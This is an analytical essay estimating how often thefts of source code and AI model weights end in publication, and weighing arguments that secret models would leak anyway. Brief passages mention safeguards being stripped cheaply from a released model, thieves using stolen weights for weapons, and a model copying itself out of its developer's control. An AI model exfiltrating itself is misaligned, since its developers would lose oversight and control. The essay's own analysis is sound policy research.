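With these assumptions, the overall share falls from 54% to 10%, mostly because they imply 150 thefts by insiders and states, an estimate based on only 11 known cases. The share for extortionists falls much less. The extortionists' row is the relevant one for a game studio that has just received a ransom note, and publication is still more likely than not in that row.

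The hobbyists' row is uncertain because it has only two unpublished cases, Suno and Xbox Underground. If the public heard of 10% of unpublished thefts instead of 20%, the corrected share would be 35%. The rows for insiders and states stay at zero whatever the detection rates, because the correction multiplies odds that are already zero. Hidden private thefts by these groups would make publication look even rarer.

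### How often victims notice

Bisogni, Asghari and van Eeten (2017), in *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip*, describe the steps by which the public usually hears of a data breach. The organisation has to detect it, then notify somebody, and then the news has to get out. For a private theft, this gives:

*d2* = chance the owner notices × chance it then tells an outsider × chance the news then becomes public

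The best recent evidence on how long intrusions go unnoticed comes from Mandiant, a Google-owned security company that investigates them. According to its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), intruders had been inside a network for a median of 14 days before anyone discovered them, up from 11 days in the previous report. For espionage, the median was 122 days.

These figures leave out intrusions that nobody has discovered. Suppose spies break into 100 companies. Forty discover the break-in, after a median of 122 days, and the other 60 never do. Investigators would report a median of 122 days, even though most of the victims still don't know about the break-in.

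In 52% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim found the first evidence itself. An outsider such as the police alerted the victim in 34% of cases, and the attacker did in 14%. In ransomware cases, the attacker alerted the victim 44% of the time. A thief who wants to use source code quietly has no reason to tell the owner, so the owner has to find the theft itself or hope that an outsider notices.

Finding an intruder doesn't always reveal what the intruder took. Companies commonly keep their computers' activity logs for 90 days. The Chinese espionage groups that used the Brickstorm back door went undetected for an average of 393 days, so a typical victim with 90 days of logs would have no record of the first 303 days. These groups also hid in network equipment that can't run ordinary security software. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) adds that such devices have little storage, which often leaves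 investigators with few traces to examine.

The Brickstorm campaign is good evidence that some source code thefts are missing from lists of known cases. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) reports that in multiple cases the intruders used valid credentials to log in to a company's internal code store and downloaded whole repositories as ZIP files. In several cases the intruders had removed their back door, and investigators found it only in old backups.

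Yoder and colleagues don't name the victims, so nobody can list them or track what happened to their code. In SecurityWeek's *Chinese Hackers Lurked Nearly 400 Days in Networks With Stealthy BrickStorm Malware*, Charles Carmakal, Mandiant's chief technology officer, says the company believes the thieves are studying the code for flaws to exploit. If so, the thieves are using the code privately, and the count of four state thefts includes none of these cases.

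The attack that Google detected in 2009 may also have led to uncounted thefts. Google didn't name the other targets, and some of them may have lost source code that never became public.

### How often victims tell anyone

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack reported the most disruptive one to somebody outside the organisation. Of those that didn't report it, 72% thought it wasn't significant enough, and 10% didn't know whom to tell.

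The 40% figure is a poor guide to source code theft, because phishing (fraudulent messages that try to trick staff) was the most disruptive attack for 69% of businesses. A company would presumably take the loss of its main product's code more seriously than a phishing attack, but it might also have a stronger reason to hide the loss. The survey also misses undetected thefts, since it covers only incidents that businesses noticed and were willing to mention.

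In July 2022 the FBI secretly gained access to the control panel of the Hive ransomware gang, where it could identify victims whether or not they came forward. Only about 20% of them reported anything to law enforcement over the next seven months, FBI director Christopher Wray said (Rev, *Attorney General Merrick Garland Makes Ransomware Announcement Transcript*, 2023). This is stronger evidence than a survey because it doesn't depend on victims' willingness to answer questions.

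It still doesn't measure *d2* for source code. Axios' *FBI wants more ransomware victims to report attacks* (2023) says that most of Hive's victims were American schools, hospitals and other critical infrastructure organisations, which seldom have valuable secret software. A victim can also tell the FBI without the public finding out, and the gang can name a victim that has told nobody.

*Estimating Dark Figures of Crime* (Bellert, Günster and Kozbur, 2026), a study of two Swiss cantons, suggests that police hear of even fewer incidents. A crime enters police records only if it happens and somebody detects or reports it, so recorded crime can rise because more crimes happen or because more are detected or reported. To separate the two causes, Bellert, Günster and Kozbur look for factors that affect only how often companies are attacked, and others that affect only how often attacks are recorded.

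In the canton of St Gallen, the police recorded cybercrime against 0.03% of companies a month. Bellert and colleagues estimate that the true figure was between 9.8% and 17.9%, which would mean the police recorded roughly one incident in 330 to 600. Their estimates for the canton of Zug range more widely, from 2.4% to 10.8%. The results are preliminary and depend on the researchers having chosen the right factors. They also cover corporate cybercrime in general, and police are more likely to hear about a serious theft than a minor incident.

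Some employers tell staff to keep quiet about breaches. In a survey by Bitdefender, which sells security products, 71% of American security professionals said they had been told to hide a breach that should have been reported, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *The Weekly Breach Breakdown* (2023). Nearly a third of respondents said they had kept one confidential. The survey doesn't show what share of breaches companies hid.

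The law makes thefts more likely to become public, but mainly when they involve personal data. *The GDPR's Rules on Data Breaches* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Asghari and colleagues, 2023) explains that under the EU's data protection law, an organisation has to notify the authorities of a personal data breach, and also the people affected if it threatens their rights.

Bisogni and colleagues compared US states to measure the effect of disclosure rules. States whose attorneys general publish the notification letters they receive had 43% more known breaches than otherwise expected, though the true effect could be anywhere from 7% to 93%. States that let companies skip notification if they judged that customers were unlikely to be harmed had 21% fewer. The researchers estimated that with strict rules everywhere, the public would have heard of 1,264 breaches in 2015 instead of 781. The public therefore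 missed about 38% of the breaches that strict rules would have revealed, even where laws required some notification. The estimate leaves out breaches that companies never detected or illegally concealed.

Nobody has measured *d2* for source code or weights, but 10% is a reasonable guess. If owners notice half of private thefts, report 40% of those to an outsider, and half of those reports become public, *d2* is 10% (50% × 40% × 50%). It is probably lower for skilled spies, and it is higher for extortionists.

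### Estimating hidden thefts from two lists

Biologists often estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and releasing them. They then make a second catch and see what fraction of it is marked. The same method can estimate how many thefts are missing from two overlapping lists. If one list has *n1* cases, the other has *n2*, and *m* cases are on both, the estimated total is:

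*N* ≈ *n1* × *n2* / *m*

Suppose newspapers report 60 source code thefts and court records contain 40, including 12 that the newspapers also reported. The newspapers therefore reported 30% of the court cases. If they also reported 30% of all thefts, there were 200 thefts in total (60 / 0.3). The two lists together contain 88 different thefts (60 + 40 − 12), so the other 112 would be on neither.

Estimating the total number of thefts from the overlap between two lists works only if being on one list makes a theft neither more nor less likely to be on the other. *drpop* (2021), which presents software for such estimates, explains that the data can't determine the total without some assumption of this kind. Newspapers often learn about thefts from court cases, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

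Bisogni and colleagues collected 430 breach notification letters published by four US states in 2014, and found 311 of those breaches in the Identity Theft Resource Center's national list of 783. They didn't use the lists for this calculation, but the formula gives a total of about 1,083 breaches (783 × 430 / 311). The Center gets many of its cases from such letters, which makes 1,083 too low. It also grouped some small breaches together and recorded others under 2013, so some breaches on both lists didn't match, which pushes the estimate up. Neither list can include a breach that the company never noticed.

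Undetected thefts are an even bigger problem for the method. Suppose there are 1,000 thefts, of which 200 are detected and 800 are not. Each list independently includes half of the detected thefts and none of the undetected ones, so each has 100 cases and they share 50. The formula gives 100 × 100 / 50 = 200, which is the correct number of detected thefts but leaves out the other 800. It would give the same answer if there were 8,000 undetected thefts, or none.

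Researchers can make separate estimates for different kinds of theft, which helps if some kinds, such as game thefts, are more likely than others to appear on both lists. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes the general approach as dividing the number of observed cases by the chance of observing one. For a kind of theft that never appears on either list, both numbers are zero, so this approach can't estimate how many thefts occurred.

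More sophisticated models don't remove the difficulty. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) shows that models can fit the same lists equally well and still give arbitrarily different totals, because they rest on different assumptions about the cases nobody saw. Researchers can't test those assumptions with the data. The paper concludes that researchers who can't find a suitable assumption should not publish an estimate. That advice seems right for thefts of source code and model weights.

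Thieves' records are more useful than another list of news stories because they can include victims who never came forward. The Lapsus$ chats and the FBI's access to Hive both revealed such victims. But outsiders rarely see the records of foreign intelligence services, whose thefts are probably the hardest to detect.

### Errors in the other direction

Some published thefts also escape notice, which makes *d1* less than 100%. Hunt writes in *the state of data breaches* that stolen data can circulate on a popular hacking forum without the victim knowing. Hunt runs a service that tells people when their personal data has leaked, and often finds no press coverage or company statement about a breach. Published source code can also go unnoticed, as Opera's Presto did for eleven months.

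The count of 41 thefts also leaves out at least five cases, such as Twitter's code, in which the published material may not have been stolen. If the material was stolen in all five, the count includes at most 81% of published thefts (22 of 27).

A lower *d1* makes the correction smaller. If the public hears of half of published thefts and 10% of private ones, an observed share of 70% implies a true share of 32% instead of 19%. The observed share would be too low only if the public missed published thefts more often than private ones. That is unlikely, because anyone who finds the files can announce the theft, while few people know about a private one.

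Thefts that are still secret may also become public later. The theft of pcAnywhere's code, for example, was missing from lists of known thefts for about six years, until shortly before the code was published. This adds to right-censoring, because nobody can track the outcome of a theft they don't know about.

In the example with 1,000 thefts, 50 were published and 950 stayed private. If a tenth of the 950 eventually become public, the true share rises from 5% to 14.5%. A correction based on today's cases can therefore be accurate so far but still underestimate the share that will eventually become public.

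The most serious cases may also take the longest to become public. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes research that found longer reporting delays for larger breaches in official records from eight US states. Those records concern personal data, but if source code thefts follow the same pattern, lists for recent years will be missing some of the most important cases.

### Secrets that nobody stole

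Even a complete list of thefts would not show how safe secrets are, just as a list of plane crashes can't show how dangerous flying is without a count of flights. For source code, we would also need to count the secret programs that nobody stole, and those almost never make the news.

The count includes 22 published thefts over about 24 years, or roughly one a year. If there were 100 comparable secrets throughout that time, each had about a 0.9% chance per year of being stolen and published, compared with about 0.009% if there were 10,000. The list of thefts fits both numbers equally well. It is also incomplete, so 22 is a minimum.

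It isn't obvious what should count as one secret. The 38,588 repositories that Lapsus$ copied from T-Mobile in a single theft could count as one secret or as tens of thousands. Researchers would also need to count the years each secret was kept, because a program kept secret for 20 years has had far more chances to leak than an AI model kept secret for six months.

The DSIT survey comes closest to providing the missing number, because it includes businesses that had no breach. It found that 69% of large businesses had identified a breach or attack in the past year, and 3% of those said they had lost assets, trade secrets or intellectual property as a result, or had them stolen. This means about 2% of all large businesses report such a loss each year. For businesses of all sizes, the figure is below about 0.2%.

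The 2% figure is probably based on fewer than ten companies' answers. It may include stolen assets unrelated to software, and it leaves out thefts that businesses didn't notice or wouldn't admit. The survey's list of outcomes also doesn't distinguish trade secrets that became public from those that stayed with the thief.

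## Whether secret models would leak anyway

When Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024, one objection was that China could use them. Mark Zuckerberg answered in an open letter that China would get leading American models whether or not their developers released them. He wrote that models fit on a thumb drive, that America's rivals are good at espionage, and that most technology companies are far from secure enough to stop theft. He argued that secrecy would fail and would "only disadvantage the U.S. and its allies", according to TIME.

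Some people argue that keeping a model secret achieves little because its weights will leak anyway. They differ on how certain a leak is and on who would end up with the model.

### From "can be breached" to "impossible to control"

A year earlier, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard had made the more sweeping claim that the spread of models is "impossible to control". Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, gave this as one reason to oppose licensing AI developers. He wrote that weights are just numbers that anyone can copy, and that people who want them can use blackmail, bribery or theft.

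In March 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen called American AI companies the "security equivalent of Swiss cheese" and said, without meaning it, that the government should nationalise OpenAI immediately. He mainly wanted to show how foolish it was for OpenAI to work in secret, according to Hetzner's *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (2024). His business partner Ben Horowitz has since argued that keeping secrets at Google and OpenAI "was always a delusion" because they employ so many Chinese nationals, according to a16z's *Ben Horowitz* (2026).

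Microsoft and other companies made a much weaker claim in July 2026, in an open letter supporting open-weight models. They wrote that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, partly because such models "can be breached". More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

Closed models can be breached. Fireworks AI signed the letter, and about three months later it was handling a breach that affected customers' incomplete models. But the signatories didn't claim that most secret models will leak, and they acknowledged that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #179 Part 2* (2026) that OpenAI and Google also signed. Both still keep their best models secret, so they presumably think secrecy benefits them.

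Zuckerberg has also become more selective about releasing models. He wrote in July 2025 that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025). In August 2026 he said that Meta would resume releasing some models and that its independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). Such criteria make sense only if withholding a model can keep it from some of the people who might misuse it.

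### A rival state or everyone

Zuckerberg's letter supports the conclusion that a rival state would get a secret model anyway, but not that everyone would. He predicted that if all models were closed, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the best ones, while start-ups, universities and small businesses missed out. This assumes that thieves would keep the models private, because if stolen weights usually became public, the start-ups and universities could download them too.

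In his essay, Howard likewise feared a society in which only groups that could afford to train powerful models, or were willing to steal them, had access to them. In *Llama Llama-3-405B?* (2024), Mowshowitz found it "curious" that Zuckerberg expected foreign spies to steal American secrets and then guard them so well.

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, told TIME that Zuckerberg admits hostile actors can easily steal advanced AI, but "his solution is to just give it to them for free". Miotti's reply is weak if China is certain to steal the models, because a release would then give China little it didn't already have, but it is stronger if theft might fail. A spy agency also has to succeed again with each new model, and the developer may tighten its security after the first theft.

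The AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gave a reply that holds even if China is certain to steal the models. He pointed out that thieves hide stolen technology so that they can exploit it secretly, whereas a release spreads it around the world. Heim also asked about dangerous people who don't work for a state. A criminal group can't break into a leading AI company as easily as a spy agency can, but it can download a released model, and it could remove the safeguards cheaply. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, said that Palisade had removed the safeguards from a smaller Llama model in minutes for 50 cents.

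Anthropic did not sign the 2026 letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded within days in a post the company published. He denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, but warned that developers can't withdraw weights after releasing them and can hardly monitor how people use them. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also doubted that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. For example, someone with a capable enough model might quickly make a dangerous virus, while developing and distributing a treatment takes years.

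Amodei did not respond to the point that closed models can be breached. This is a gap in his reply, because his greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will use AI to gain permanent military superiority. Such a government could benefit from a stolen model even if the model never became public and no company ever released one. Safety tests before release would not prevent the theft.

### The yearly chance of a public leak

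For the claim that everyone will have the model, the relevant number is the chance that its weights become public without the developer's consent. Adding leaks by recipients and accidents to leaks through theft gives:

yearly chance of a public leak ≈ theft rate × publication share + rate of leaks by recipients or accident

If 10% of secret models are stolen each year, 10% of those thefts lead to publication, and another 1% of models leak in other ways, a secret model has a 2% chance of becoming public each year. Over two years, the chance is about 4% (1 − 0.98²). If the three rates are instead 50%, 80% and 10%, the chance is 50% a year and 75% over two years.

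| Assumptions | Theft rate | Publication share | Other leaks | Half a year | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10% | 1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Certain theft, rarely published | 100% | 10% | 1% | 6% | 11% | 21% |
| High | 50% | 80% | 10% | 29% | 50% | 75% |

These inputs are illustrative. The sum is slightly too high when both parts are large, because a model can leak by both routes in the same year. The exact yearly figure for the last row is 46%. The middle row, which is close to Zuckerberg's forecast, assumes that spies steal the model every year, but there is still a 79% chance that the public doesn't have it after two years.

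Past cases help estimate only the publication share. Nobody knows how often thieves take the weights of leading models, and the rate of leaks by recipients depends largely on how many people a developer gives the files to. The publication share also varies so much by thief that it is better to calculate each kind of theft separately. Suppose that in a given year there is a 20% chance that a state steals the weights, a 2% chance that an extortionist does and a 1% chance that an activist does. If the publication shares are 5%, 60% and 85%, these thefts add 1, 1.2 and 0.85 percentage points to the yearly chance of a leak. In this example, the state is ten times as likely as the extortionist to steal the model but slightly less likely to cause a public leak.

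The 2024 *Open model weights report* from NTIA, a US government agency, assesses open-weight release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with existing technologies, including closed models. The argument that secret models would leak anyway implies that this added risk is close to zero. With the low inputs, however, releasing a model raises the chance from 4% to 100% that the public has it within two years. Even with the high inputs, a quarter of secret models stay secret, and secrecy usually delays the publication of the rest.

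A release also helps universities and law-abiding companies, which can use released weights openly but could be sued for using stolen ones. If a leak were certain, this would be a good reason to release the model first.

### Until an open model catches up

A leaked model gives the public something new only until an open-weight model matches it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026) put the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open ones and said the gap had been stable for several years. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), *MIT Technology Review* reported in October 2026 that open models were a few months behind and that the top eight models on one leaderboard were all closed.

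Over six months, the chance of a leak is 1% with the low inputs and 29% with the high ones. The chance of a leak that matters is lower, because publication takes time. In the ten past thefts with usable dates, the median delay before publication was about three months. If a theft is equally likely at any point in the six months and publication always follows three months later, half of the published thefts become public after the six months end, which is too late to matter.

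Open models may take longer to catch up on some abilities. In the summer of 2026, Mowshowitz thought they would probably match Claude Mythos within a year. By then, more than a year could have passed since Anthropic launched it. Companies could use that time to fix the security flaws that such a model can find.

A short window makes leaks less important, but it supports another argument for release, that secrecy soon becomes pointless because someone gives away something just as good. In *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, the security engineer Alec Muffett makes roughly this argument about Unix, an operating system owned by the American telecoms company AT&T. He says universities received its source code under strict conditions that people largely ignored. Enthusiasts copied and hoarded the code, which gave them influence over others who lacked it. This lasted from about 1975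 to 1995, when Linux, a free alternative, became good enough to replace Unix.

Although Muffett offers the history of Unix as a reason not to bother securing model weights, by his own account unauthorised copies stayed among insiders for about 20 years, and Unix lost its advantage to a free competitor, not to a leak. A secret AI model would lose its advantage the same way only if other developers keep releasing models nearly as good.

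### Weights compared with source code

Most of the thefts in the record involved software or documents. A leading model's weights differ from these in several ways, most obviously in their larger size, which Heim thinks makes stealing them easier to prevent and detect than stealing code.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, makes a similar case in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Almost nobody, even among a company's own researchers, needs direct access to the weights, so the company could keep them in a data centre and limit how much data leaves it. A group of servers sending out a million 4-kilobyte answers a day would send 4 gigabytes. If the company blocked anything beyond that, an intruder who used the entire allowance would need 500 days to extract a trillion-weight model of 2,000 gigabytes. Building such a system is hard, and Brundage acknowledges that existing tools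 aren't ready for models of this size.

The thumb drive in Zuckerberg's example could hold a large model. Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 820 gigabytes, and some thumb drives hold more than that. *Classified frontier* (cobazpost, 2026) describes how people carried the weights of OpenAI's o3, a leading model, by hand in cases to Venado, a US government supercomputer with no internet connection. Those people had permission, whereas a thief with a thumb drive would have to plug it into a machine that holds the weights and then get it out of the building.

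A model's size is much less of an obstacle to sharing it once a thief has the files. People shared Llama 3.1 405B by torrent, for example. Hardware limits how many people can use a leaked model, since a trillion-weight model at two bytes per weight would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips. Muffett says hobbyists already run a model with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers, though these are presumably slow. Criminals and companies could rent better machines. The need for expensive hardware may not discourage a thief from posting weights, since it didn't keep Cisco's or Yandex's code from leaking.

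Thieves' motives affect the publication share more directly. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, lists what an attacker might do with a leading model:

- remove its safeguards and use it for surveillance or weapons development
- sell it to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million
- use an unreleased model to speed up the thief's own AI research
- publish it for ideological reasons

Banerjee adds that a model might copy itself out of its developer's control. Only ideological thieves would clearly want to publish what they stole, and Banerjee thinks activists are very unlikely to be able to steal a leading model. The list also suggests that a good open model reduces the reward for stealing a secret one that is only a few months ahead.

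The list omits extortion, however. In most known cases, extortionists published what they took, and an AI company whose product is a single file would be an attractive victim. The company might pay, since publication could cost it far more than a source code leak would cost a game studio, but it couldn't check that the thieves had deleted their copies. The list also omits people like White, the Lapsus$ leader, who seemed to enjoy leaking for its own sake.

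A state might also publish weights to hurt the company or country that owns them, as the Shadow Brokers may have done with the NSA's tools. Banerjee thinks this is unlikely because the world would find out about the theft. The developer could train its model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any suspicious copy. This would identify the model but not the thief, and a state could post the files anonymously. After ten years, nobody has publicly identified the Shadow Brokers. So the risk of exposure probably deters a state less than the prospect of giving the model to every other rival.

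Investors seem to expect leading models to remain exclusive long enough to make money. The forum user Jordan asked why they had put $40 billion into OpenAI if several governments would immediately steal whatever it built. One possible answer is that a spy agency that keeps the weights to itself takes few of OpenAI's customers. So the investment is weak evidence that investors don't expect a public leak, but almost no evidence about private theft.

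Model weights should be stolen less often than code because the files are so large. The share of thefts that end in publication could be higher or lower than for code, because the thieves' motives differ. Spies have more reason to steal a leading model than a video game, which would lower the share. But extortionists and angry insiders would have much the same reasons to publish weights as they do to publish code.

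### One leak is enough

Leaked models have spread quickly, which is good evidence for part of the argument that secret models would leak anyway. NovelAI's model, LLaMA and Miqu all spread within days, and none of their developers could undo the leak.

Brundage, who thinks companies can protect weights, accepts that an attacker needs to succeed only once. The problem is worse when several companies have equally good models, because a leak from any of them gives the public the same abilities. If five companies each have a 2% yearly chance of a leak, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and if each has a 50% chance, it is 97%. Ladish warned in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* that companies' security was inadequate, though he considered the problem "quite solvable".

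But the speed of these leaks shows only what happens after weights become public, not how often secret weights become public, because a list of leaked models leaves out every model that stayed secret. Most well-known leaks also began with a developer giving copies to outsiders. In AXRP's *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (2024), Ladish called the LLaMA leak "pretty predictable" because Meta had given thousands of researchers access. A developer can avoid that risk by letting researchers study a model on the developer's computers, as the senators suggested to Meta.

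Companies that keep their weights to themselves have been much better at preventing leaks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each offered the public language models with secret weights since spring 2023, a total of about 11 company-years. The weights of their leading secret models are not known to have become public in that time. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, and its weights were still secret well after open-weight models had overtaken it.

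| Yearly chance of a public leak at each company | Chance of no leak in 11 company-years |
|---|---|
| 2% | 80% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 0.05% |

If each company had a 50% yearly chance of a leak, a record this clean would be about a 1-in-2,000 event. The high inputs are therefore almost certainly wrong for these three companies so far. Their record is weak evidence about whether the yearly chance is closer to 2% or 10%, and about thefts where the thief doesn't publish what was taken. The calculation also assumes the same risk every year, although leading models are now more valuable to thieves and AI has made hacking easier.

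Someone can believe that every model will leak without favouring the release of them all. Mowshowitz argues that people who believe secrets are impossible to keep should want to stop dangerous models before anyone builds them, since by their own reasoning it would be too late afterwards.
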